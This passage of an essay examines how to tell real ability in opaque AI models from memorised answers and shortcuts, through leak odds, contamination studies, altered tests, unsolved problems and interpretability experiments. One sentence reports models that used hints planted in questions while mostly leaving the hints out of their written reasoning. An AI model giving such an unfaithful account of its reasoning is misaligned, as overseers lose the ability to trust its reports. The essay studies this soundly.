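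Even if its training data were published in full, a learned system could still pass a test by using shortcuts. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) discusses a network that climate scientists trained to stand in for part of a climate model. It was highly accurate on its test cases but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 degrees Celsius, beyond anything in its training examples. The philosopher Kawamleh blames the failure on the network's reliance on correlations in its examples rather than a representation of convection, the physical process that produced them. The training data was not hidden, as it came from an existing physical model, but the scientists could not see from the weights or the good test score that the network's method would stop working in a warmer world.

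The score may also measure something other than the model. Mozilla notes that the scores it compares for two leading models, Fable 5 and Sol, are for deployed systems with fallbacks, which pass some requests to another model. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size, components and architecture.

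If such a product correctly multiplies two ten-digit numbers, the answer may have come from the network, from a calculator program that the harness ran or, in principle, from a person. The Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine, won its games because a chess player was hiding in the cabinet. A calculator can fairly count as part of an agent, but a tester who wants to credit the model alone has to know that the calculator was switched off. A hidden person would invalidate a test of either the agent or the model.

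### What a possible leak does to the odds

The odds formula used earlier for the imitation game shows how much a hidden fact can weaken a test. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a certain ability. A model with the ability passes the test 90% of the time, and one without it passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the odds that the model has the ability are 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1.

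Now suppose there is a 60% chance that the answers leaked into the training data, and that a leak makes a pass 90% likely even without the ability. A model without the ability has a 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 chance of passing with a leak and a 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 chance of passing without one, for a total of 0.58. A model with the ability still passes 90% of the time, so the odds that a model that passes has the ability are only 0.9 / 0.58, or about 1.6 to 1.

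| Chance of a leak | Chance of a pass without the ability | Odds of ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 5 to 1 |
| 60% | 58% | about 1.6 to 1 |
| 100% | 90% | 1 to 1 |

Even a 10% chance of a leak nearly halves the odds that a system that passes has the ability, but a pass remains some evidence of ability until a leak is certain. If the developer opened its records, the odds would go back up to 9 to 1 if they showed no leak, or down to 1 to 1 if they showed one. Without the records, the odds lie between those two figures, and opacity gives the tester no reason to favour the lower one.

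A failure would be stronger evidence than a pass. With the same 60% chance of a leak, a model without the ability fails 42% of the time and a model with it fails 10% of the time, so a failure makes the odds about 4 to 1 against the ability. The claim that a model has the ability is therefore testable, since a failed test can count this strongly against it.

More tests help little if they share the same weakness. Suppose a model passes ten tests that all come from one collection of questions, and the whole collection either leaked or did not. If it leaked, a model without the ability would do as well as a model with it. Because of that possibility, the first pass puts the odds that the model has the ability at about 1.6 to 1, and the other nine raise them only to about 1.7 to 1. If a leak were impossible, ten independent passes would make the odds more than three billion to one. After the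 first pass, one pass on new questions, written after training ended and never published, would raise the odds to about 14 to 1, more than the nine other old tests would. Chen and colleagues are right that evidence of intelligence accumulates, but it does so only across tests that would not all go wrong for the same hidden reason.

The same calculation applies to shortcuts and outside help. The tester has to estimate how often a system without the ability would pass, and opacity makes that estimate higher and less certain.

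### The opacity of human minds

Nobody can tell what a person can do by examining their brain either. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, says that human minds are often opaque to one another in Humphreys's sense, and partly opaque to themselves. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an argument by Zerilli and three co-authors that people may be applying a double standard when they demand explanations from machines that they often cannot give for their own decisions. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) considers whether it is too much to demand transparency of both machines and people, and answers that we demand only "justification to an extent", not full transparency.

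This comparison defeats the claim that an opaque system could never be shown to be intelligent, because the claim would apply equally to every human being. It does not show that the same score means as much from a model as from a person. An examiner knows a great deal about a human candidate before the exam begins. The candidate has the same kind of brain as the examiner, who knows from experience what it is like to work out an answer and to remember one. The candidate also had a familiar kind of childhood and education. Somebody who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for eighty years would read about ten billion words, while a language model's training text often runs to trillions of tokens. The candidate is therefore much less likely than the model to have already seen an obscure question.

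People also have long experience of how human judgement goes wrong. *Conceptualising Contestability*, a 2021 paper on challenging algorithmic decisions, grants that human decision-making is opaque but points to the written rules, training and panels that institutions have developed to deal with its faults. People are still discovering the corresponding problems with algorithms. Exams likewise depend on what teachers have learned about students. A teacher knows that a student who can solve an unfamiliar problem in mechanics can almost certainly read a graph too. Without testing a language model, nobody can assume that its abilities go together in the same way.

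All this background knowledge lowers the chance that a person would pass without having the ability, but it isn't evidence that machines lack the ability. Block's Martians, who behave as we do but have quite different mechanisms, would also lack our biology and upbringing. We would have to test them more thoroughly than we test each other, but they might still pass.

Experimenters can also do things to a model that they cannot do to a person. They can put the same question to a thousand fresh copies, wording it differently each time, and no copy will remember an earlier version as a person would. Experimenters can also run a model again from exactly the same state with one word of the input changed, or record every number the network computes and alter any of them to see what happens. With enough money, a developer could train a second model after removing the suspect questions from the data.

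A model, then, is in some ways easier to investigate than a brain, but only for someone with full access to its weights and data. Outside testers of a closed product lack the familiarity that helps when testing people, and they can't run most of the experiments that could make up for that lack. Much of this disadvantage comes from secrecy, which companies could reduce, and comparatively little from the nature of neural networks.

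### Where the output can be checked

Opacity can also be harmless. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses an old distinction in the philosophy of science between discovery (coming up with an idea) and justification (showing that it is right). Duede argues that a network's opacity doesn't affect whether scientists should believe a result if they use the network only to find a promising idea and then justify that idea by other means.

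One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and an algebraic property called its signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and three of the measurements accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians used these three to form a conjecture, found exceptions and revised it. Their proof of the revised version does not depend on anything about the network.

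In another case, a network forecast the locations of earthquake aftershocks much better than the best existing theory. The network scored 0.85 and the theory 0.583, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Geophysicists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. They could then improve the theory and test it in the usual ways, whether or not anything inside the network corresponded to those quantities.

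Duede accepts that opacity still matters when the output is the finding, as when a network predicts the shape of a protein. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, likewise treats networks' usefulness for discovery as uncontroversial and justification as more demanding. Even when a finding needs justification, opacity need not rule out trust. Buijsman and Durán describe the view that a person may reasonably believe the output of a reliable model. On this view, the signs of reliability are validation, robustness tests, a record of success and expert knowledge. People already trust measuring instruments on this basis, and Boge notes that even the manufacturers typically know only up to a point how they work in detail.

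However, a correct output is only evidence that a system is intelligent. A computer-checked proof is correct no matter what produced it, but how much it shows about the producer's abilities depends on how the producer arrived at it. Schliesser discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's image of an AI that reaches an answer as if by helicopter, without the journey that would have taught people about the terrain. Schliesser worried that such answers would need ever more skilled checking. Proof-checking software has since taken over much of that work in mathematics, but it does not reconstruct the journey, and an expert still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

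OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows that a result can be verified while its origin is disputed. The proof is computer-checked, so nobody needs to understand the system that found it to accept the theorem, but there is a dispute about where the ideas came from. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that mathematicians working on closely related results had used OpenAI's coding tool for months, including with unpublished drafts. OpenAI denies any ties to their research, according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026). It initially said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI also says one of the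 mathematicians' prompts in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Popular AI found no evidence that the private work had been used to train the model.

If a central idea did come from those drafts, the proof would still show that the system could complete a long and difficult argument, which few people can do. But it would be weaker evidence that the system can come up with such an idea itself.

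## Tests that separate ability from memorised answers and shortcuts

When facts about a system are hidden, a good score can have several explanations, but an experimenter can often rule some of them out by changing the test. Psychologists learned how to do this partly from Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which grew out of a 2025 lecture. Some observers suspected the trainer of signalling the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

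By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found that the horse Hans was watching questioners' faces for slight changes of expression and using them to decide when to stop tapping. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and also when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Questioners made these changes unintentionally, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

People had looked for fraud in the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, and there was none. Pfungst asked what besides arithmetic could produce the right number of taps. He then tested the horse with questioners who did not know the answer, so that it could still succeed by adding but not by relying on what the questioner knew.

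Learned systems can succeed by using shortcuts. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that was good at recognising horses in a standard collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small tag in one corner naming their source, and the classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Testing the classifier on more photographs from the same collection would not have exposed this shortcut, because many of the horse pictures would have had the tag too.

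### Looking for leaked questions

When a language model answers test questions correctly, the most obvious explanation other than ability is that the answers were in its training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) checked six models from 2024 and 2025 for signs of this in three ways. The questions came from MMLU, a public collection of thousands of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

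Reddy M and Karmakar first took nine questions from each subject, 513 in all, and searched the web for each one. They flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word strings. Overall, 13.8% of the questions met this test. In philosophy 67% did, but that is only six of nine questions. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that leaks add about four percentage points to the models' scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4, not by comparing scores with and without a leak.

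A question may be on the web without any model having memorised it, so the second experiment tested whether the models depended on familiar wording. GPT-4o rewrote about a hundred other questions in two ways, once in different words and once by describing the main people or things instead of naming them. Neither rewrite changed the correct answer.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded | Described indirectly |
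|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The two models with the highest scores lost the most, about 14 points each, as expected if familiar wording had helped them. But an indirect description also adds a step to the problem, so some of the fall may reflect harder questions. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and did better on its own rewordings than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1's result looks like a mistake, because it is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the model's developer had reported about 91% on the full test. Leaving it out raises the average fall for indirect descriptions from 7.0 to 7.7 points, so the main finding still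 holds. The breakdown by subject is less reliable. It shows falls of 20 points in law and ethics, but its figures imply an average fall of 11.5 points, even though they should come from the same answers as the 7.0-point average.

In the third experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar hid part of each of the 513 questions. In one version, the model saw the question and the correct answer and had to write out a hidden wrong option. In the other, it had to fill in the longest word of the question, which had been removed. On average, 72.5% of the questions produced at least one result that they counted as a sign of memorisation. This count is too generous, because the longest word is often easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, and language models learn to do something close to this in training. Reproducing a wrong option word for word is harder to explain without earlier exposure, and five of the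 models did so for between 13% and 21% of the questions.

One method gave a figure of 13.8% and another gave 72.5% for the same 513 questions. Without the training data, outsiders can show that some leakage is likely but cannot say how much there was.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, avoid the problem of memorised answers by using each test only once. They base the method on the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is used for only one message. Every six months a program makes new questions from recently posted research articles. The model must put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences that fill a gap, or pick the passage that comes next. After the models have taken the test, the team publishes the questions and retires them.

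The team then compares each model's scores on old public tests with its scores on the matching new ones, dividing the gap between the two scores by their average. A model that scores 80% on the public test and 40% on the new one gets 40/60, or 0.67, and a model with equal scores gets 0. To check that the new tests were stable, the team generated one of them 32 times from the same articles. A small Llama model's scores on the 32 versions had a standard deviation of less than one point. Model rankings on the new tests also roughly matched those on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The rank correlations were between 0.61 and 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order.

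A gap between the two scores does not always mean that questions leaked, because a model may be worse at putting sentences in order than at solving mathematics problems. The comparison is more informative when one model's gap is much larger than the others', since they all took the same tests. One reason to make such comparisons is a 2023 study, cited by Liang and colleagues, in which further training brought a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, level with GPT-4 on tests such as MMLU.

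### What follows from a failure

Models often pass a familiar test and then fail a slightly altered one. Critics take this fragility as evidence that the model never had the ability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare the model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's. They set out the argument as follows:

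1. If a model has an ability, it should perform reliably on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails some task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The argument justifies only lower confidence that the model has the ability. As in the earlier calculation of odds, how far confidence should fall depends on how likely a model with the ability would be to fail that task anyway. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument can be sound but raise four difficulties in applying it.

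A model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry". A model receives this word as a few tokens, perhaps *str*, *aw* and *berry*, so it has no direct access to the letters it is supposed to count. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a limitation of perception. Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Tiredness or distraction can spoil a person's performance without removing the competence, and tokenisation may do the same to a model's performance.

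This defence could excuse any failure unless independent evidence supports it. In the strawberry case, anyone can test it. If tokenisation is the obstacle, the model should do much better when the letters are separated by spaces, and it should also be able to count words in a list. A model that still failed would have a problem with counting. Van Duijn and colleagues describe another such obstacle. A model that has had only pretraining may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, yet give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

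People also make predictable mistakes on questions that are well within their abilities. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, even though they know the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues see a similar mistake in how models answer an old riddle about a boy whose father dies in a car crash and whose surgeon then says, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have kept giving that answer even when the riddle is changed so that the mother dies. Nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason, so the riddle doesn't show that models can't.

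A parallel of this kind needs checking in detail, because two systems can make the same type of error at very different rates. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 openly available models written versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with human data. The Stroop task involves naming a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different colour. Conflict between the two lowered people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5%, and the models' from 92.6% to 55.5%. Both groups showed the effect that psychologists look for, but it was much larger in the models. Most of the models answered without intermediate reasoning, and many were small, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

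**How new a question must be.** If a test question differs from one in the training data only in its characters' names, a model might answer it from memory. But no question is new in every respect, and people also rely on having met similar problems before. Grzankowski and colleagues think critics should say how much novelty a test requires, and call the issue murky. It becomes clearer once the tester specifies which explanation other than ability the test is meant to rule out. Rewording a question makes it harder for a model to recall an exact text. The tester has to change the problem itself to rule out what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions.

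Mitchell and Martha Lewis made such a change to a kind of puzzle on which GPT-3 had reportedly matched or beaten people. In a typical puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver must apply the same change to *pqrs*. Lewis and Mitchell supplied an invented alphabet that either reordered some letters or used symbols instead of letters. The puzzles required the same reasoning, but the alphabet familiar from the models' training no longer helped. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did substantially worse.

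Whether a system passes a test can depend on how finely the tester defines the ability. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a machine without it has no beliefs. If a belief is only whatever guides a system's assertions and choices, even a chess program may have some. Addition raises the same problem. A model that adds ten-digit numbers perfectly but makes mistakes with hundred-digit ones might or might not count as able to add, and most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a hundred digits. Testers can avoid some of this trouble by saying before the test which failures would count against the ability.

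### Judging machines by human methods

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that a human-centred bias distorts many of these judgements in two ways. People may overlook an obstacle, such as tokenisation or an unfamiliar answer format, that hides a model's competence. They may also find that a model does as well as people but uses a different method, and conclude from that difference alone that the method cannot be general. Van Duijn and colleagues add that comparisons are often unequal, since human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the model gets a single question with no examples.

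Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, worry about the opposite mistake of inferring that a machine uses human-like mechanisms because its behaviour is human-like. They call this the ascription fallacy. Their main target is Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that researchers trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts human choices well, and its makers present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that Centaur was trained to predict human choices, so its success is no evidence that it reaches those choices as people do.

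They tried to show this by getting similar results from systems they regard as non-cognitive. They used a game in which the player chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet, but on 30% of trips it goes to the other one. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. A player who acts from habit repeats the choice of ship that last led to treasure. A player who plans realises that treasure found after an unusual trip is a reason to take the other ship next time. People mix the two strategies.

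Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose language models, with no special training, a file of information about the game's rewards and measured how well each predicted a human player's choices. The score is −log p, the loss used in next-token prediction, where p is the probability the model gave to the player's actual choice. Lower is better, and tossing a coin would give 0.693. The last column converts each average score back into a probability.

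| System | Average loss per choice | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the reward file | 0.54 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the reward file | 0.58 | 56% |
| Standard psychological model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick without current rewards | 0.67 | 51% |
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |

The comparison is approximate, because Da Pelo and colleagues estimated their systems' probabilities from repeated answers, while Centaur's come directly from the model. Still, Llama 4 Maverick came close to Centaur, and the difference was not statistically significant.

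The second-last row of figures shows that when the team removed information about the reward on the current trial, the predictions of Llama 4 Maverick fell almost to chance. A person choosing a spaceship does not yet know what the trip will bring, so the file had contained a clue that the human player lacked. The experiment therefore illustrates the general warning that a model can fit human behaviour well for an unimpressive reason, but it gives much less support to the claim that an ordinary language model can do what Centaur does.

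Calling these systems non-cognitive is also a problem because they are language models, and whether language models have cognitive abilities is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks they do will see the result as one cognitive system matching another. The argument would have been stronger if the same predictions had come from something everyone agrees is unintelligent, such as a short formula.

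Da Pelo and colleagues use an independent standard, a list of four mechanisms that psychologists think people use in the game. Centaur met the criteria for only one, keeping information available between a choice and its outcome. Among those it lacked was a memory limited to three or four items. Lacking that limit counts against Centaur as a theory of the human mind, which ought to include human limits, but it would be a strange objection to Centaur's intelligence, since remembering more doesn't make anyone less intelligent. Block's Martians, whose minds work differently from ours, would also fail a test for human mechanisms.

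### Problems whose answers nobody had

Pfungst's first control was to use questioners who did not know the answer. When the question is an unsolved problem, no questioner knows the answer, and no published solution can have been in the training data. AI systems solved several well-known unsolved problems in 2026.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, published on 8 September, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science, and the proof is machine-checked. On 24 November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns many-dimensional shapes with flat faces. Any two corners of an ordinary cube are at most three edges apart. A cube in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, yet a path of 100 edges is always enough. The conjecture held that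 a fairly short path exists in every such shape, in the sense that its length never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. The disproof passed the proof-checking program Lean, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

People using general-purpose models also deciphered dozens of historical ciphers that had defeated earlier codebreakers. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, 2026) describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. A proof-checker can't confirm a decipherment, but if the message is long enough, getting sensible text is strong evidence that the key is right. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 2⁸⁸ possible keys. English text carries about 3.2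 fewer bits per letter than random letters. About 88/3.2, or 28, letters are therefore normally enough to leave only one key that gives sensible text, though more complicated ciphers need longer messages.

The ciphers also show why relying on how probable a sentence is can be a shortcut in one test and a legitimate method in another. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable, and only 13% of the time when it was improbable. Later reasoning models did much better but remained sensitive to probability. This sensitivity is a fault in a decoder who knows the rule, because the rule gives the answer however unlikely the sentence is, but a codebreaker who lacks the key has to rely on what people were likely to write.

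None of these results can be retrieval of a known answer. Blind search is not a plausible explanation either, even with 10,000 agents. A proof of only 100 steps, with ten options at each, would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so something must have guided the agents towards promising ones. The results don't show what it was. It might have been a new idea, or a combination of known techniques that nobody had tried together, which is also how much of human mathematics gets done. The results show the ability of the whole system rather than of one model answering one question. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about a hundred years.

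The results are also a selected sample, because companies choose which successes to announce and outsiders do not know how many other problems the same systems failed to solve. The ciphers are better evidence than the theorems in this respect. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that AI users had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Because the list already existed, nobody could have chosen its entries to suit the models. This result shows a general ability to break historical ciphers, at least with a person's help, but it does not show any other ability.

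A system tested on an unsolved problem can't have memorised a finished answer, but it may have received hints, so the dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof matters here. If an important idea did reach the system from other mathematicians' unpublished work, which OpenAI denies, those mathematicians helped it unknowingly, as Clever Hans's questioners helped the horse.

### A test with an expiry date

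The research group Epoch AI designed a test in which it could control more of the inputs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a new way of training AI that worked as well as one in a recent research paper. The models had never seen the paper. Its human-designed method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time.

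This is a demanding standard, since most human researchers would not match a particular successful paper on request. Failing to meet it does not mean the models lack inventiveness altogether, and a single comparison method cannot establish much about AI research as a whole. But the result shows that success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of discovery. One likely reason is that agents can check a step of a proof immediately and with little effort, while finding out whether a training method works takes a long and expensive experiment.

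Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but still did not fully match the human result. Because these models already knew of the method, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from greater ability and how much from having learned the answer. The test had stopped being sound within one generation of models, which is why Liang and colleagues retire their questions. The remaining shortfall shows that knowing of the method was not enough to make full use of it.

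### Borrowing from the study of infants and animals

In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview in Quanta Magazine, Mitchell argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. Mitchell's six principles for testing AI models, published in *AI Magazine* the same year, draw on the study of infants and animals, who also cannot simply explain how they think. Some of the principles are about the researchers themselves. For example, researchers should remember how readily people see human qualities in other things, as when they mistake a monkey's look of terror for a smile.

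Mitchell puts most emphasis on controlling for other possible explanations, including ones that would undermine the researcher's own hypothesis. One of her examples is a 2007 study in which infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill. One character pushed the climber up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, nearly all chose the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce after being hindered instead, the infants' preference changed, and when it bounced in both scenes, the infants chose each character about equally often. The first group replied in 2015, using new experiments to challenge the second group's puppet show. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference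 for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI has too few debates like this, in which researchers test each other's explanations through experiments over many years.

Her remaining advice is to vary the test questions, as she and Lewis did with the alphabets, and to be curious about how a system gets its answers. Her group did the latter with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's model o3 had scored 87.5% on a harder set of such puzzles. Mitchell's group asked people and three reasoning models, including o3, to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When they got the grid right, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models' other rules were wrong or fitted the examples without using the concept the puzzle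 was about.

A score based only on the grids would have missed this difference. But the experiment relies on the rules the models wrote down, which may not match what the models did. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study in which experimenters put hints in their questions. The models used the hints to reach their answers, but only a minority of their written reasoning included them. A model could similarly write down the intended rule for a puzzle after producing the grid in some other way, and checking for that requires evidence from inside the network.

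## What looking inside the models has shown and what it cannot settle

Researchers get mechanistic evidence by measuring the activity inside a network or by altering it. Much of what they have learned comes from very small networks and from language models that are several generations old.

### Reading a variable and changing it

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the layer's activity. To test whether this activity carries some piece of information, such as whether the text mentions a politician, a researcher records the activity for many texts, labels each text yes or no, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activity alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts yes if the total is positive and no if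 it is negative. If the probe also labels new texts correctly, the activity carries the information.

A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. *The Mimicry Trap* (Gilestro) describes a study in which Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to recover the latitude and longitude of cities from the activity of Llama 2 models, which had not been trained on maps. The models might use these coordinates to answer questions about distance, or the coordinates might be a by-product, like factory smoke, which shows how hard the machines are working but could be blown away without slowing them down.

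Researchers therefore also switch off part of the network, copy in activity from a run on a different input, or push the activity towards a chosen value, and see how the output changes. If altering the activity that stands for a variable changes the output as a real change in the variable would, the network was using that activity. A probe alone can't show this, because it only detects a correlation.

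### A model that kept track of a board

The best-known experiment to combine the two methods used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves does not directly show who holds each square now.

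Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves, each game written as a list of squares such as E3, D3, C5. The model was trained only to predict the next move and never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory of particular games cannot explain this, because another copy trained without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

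Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time. The table gives the share of squares the probes got wrong, using whichever layer gave the best result.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters, no training | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
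| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so it might have learned to work out the board from traces of the moves. Its success would then be evidence about the probe rather than the model. The untrained network provides a check because it also preserves some information about the moves. The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on that network, so most of the improvement on the trained one must have come from what the model learned.

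To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activity in the middle of a calculation until the probe's output was a board with one square changed. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as mistakes any illegal moves it included and legal ones it left out. Over 1,000 positions, the alteration cut the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so the model could not have taken the answer from a game in its training data. The average still fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which shows that the model was using its record of the board to choose moves.

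The failure of the linear probes suggested that the model stored the board nonlinearly. Neel Nanda and others found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and the probes read nearly every square correctly. The model predicts moves for both sides in turn, and it can use the same rule for both if it represents discs as "mine" and "yours". A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for "black" receives contradictory examples.

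*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a philosophical review of this research, reports that *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found similar internal boards in newer and larger models. It also describes the limits of this evidence. The original model seems to rely less on its board near the end of a game, and other researchers found that it also uses cruder rules. Some neurons, for example, track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage. An Othello board is also a tiny, closed world of 64 squares, each with three possible states. A model that can track it might still fail to track the open-ended world that people write about.

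### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) went further. They trained small networks on examples of modular addition and recovered a network's whole method for producing the answers. Modular arithmetic counts round a loop, as a clock does. On a loop of 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, 55 + 71 comes to 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full loop.

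The network treats each number as an angle. The number a becomes a turn through a/113 of a circle, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. Adding two numbers then means making one turn after the other, and trigonometry gives the result from the separate cosines and sines:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A turn that goes past a full circle ends up at the right place without any extra step. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score that is highest when turning back by c leads to the starting point. On a circle where the angle grows k times as fast, that score is

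cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

On one slow circle, the numbers next to the right answer score almost as well as the answer itself, so the network adds up the scores from about five circles with different values of k. Two circles, with speeds chosen here for illustration, show the effect for 55 + 71.

| Candidate answer | Slow circle (k = 1) | Fast circle (k = 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, the right answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
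| 14 | 1.00 (0.998) | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 1.00 (0.998) | 1.58 |

The slow circle barely distinguishes 13 from 14, and the fast one barely distinguishes 13 from 30, but together they pick out 13.

At first the network answered every sum in its training set correctly but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues disabled either the circle method or everything else at different stages of training, and found that the circle method had grown gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped as the network lost those answers, under a training penalty on large parameters that favours compact methods. Tests on the training sums alone would not have revealed the change, because the network's score on them was perfect before and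 after.

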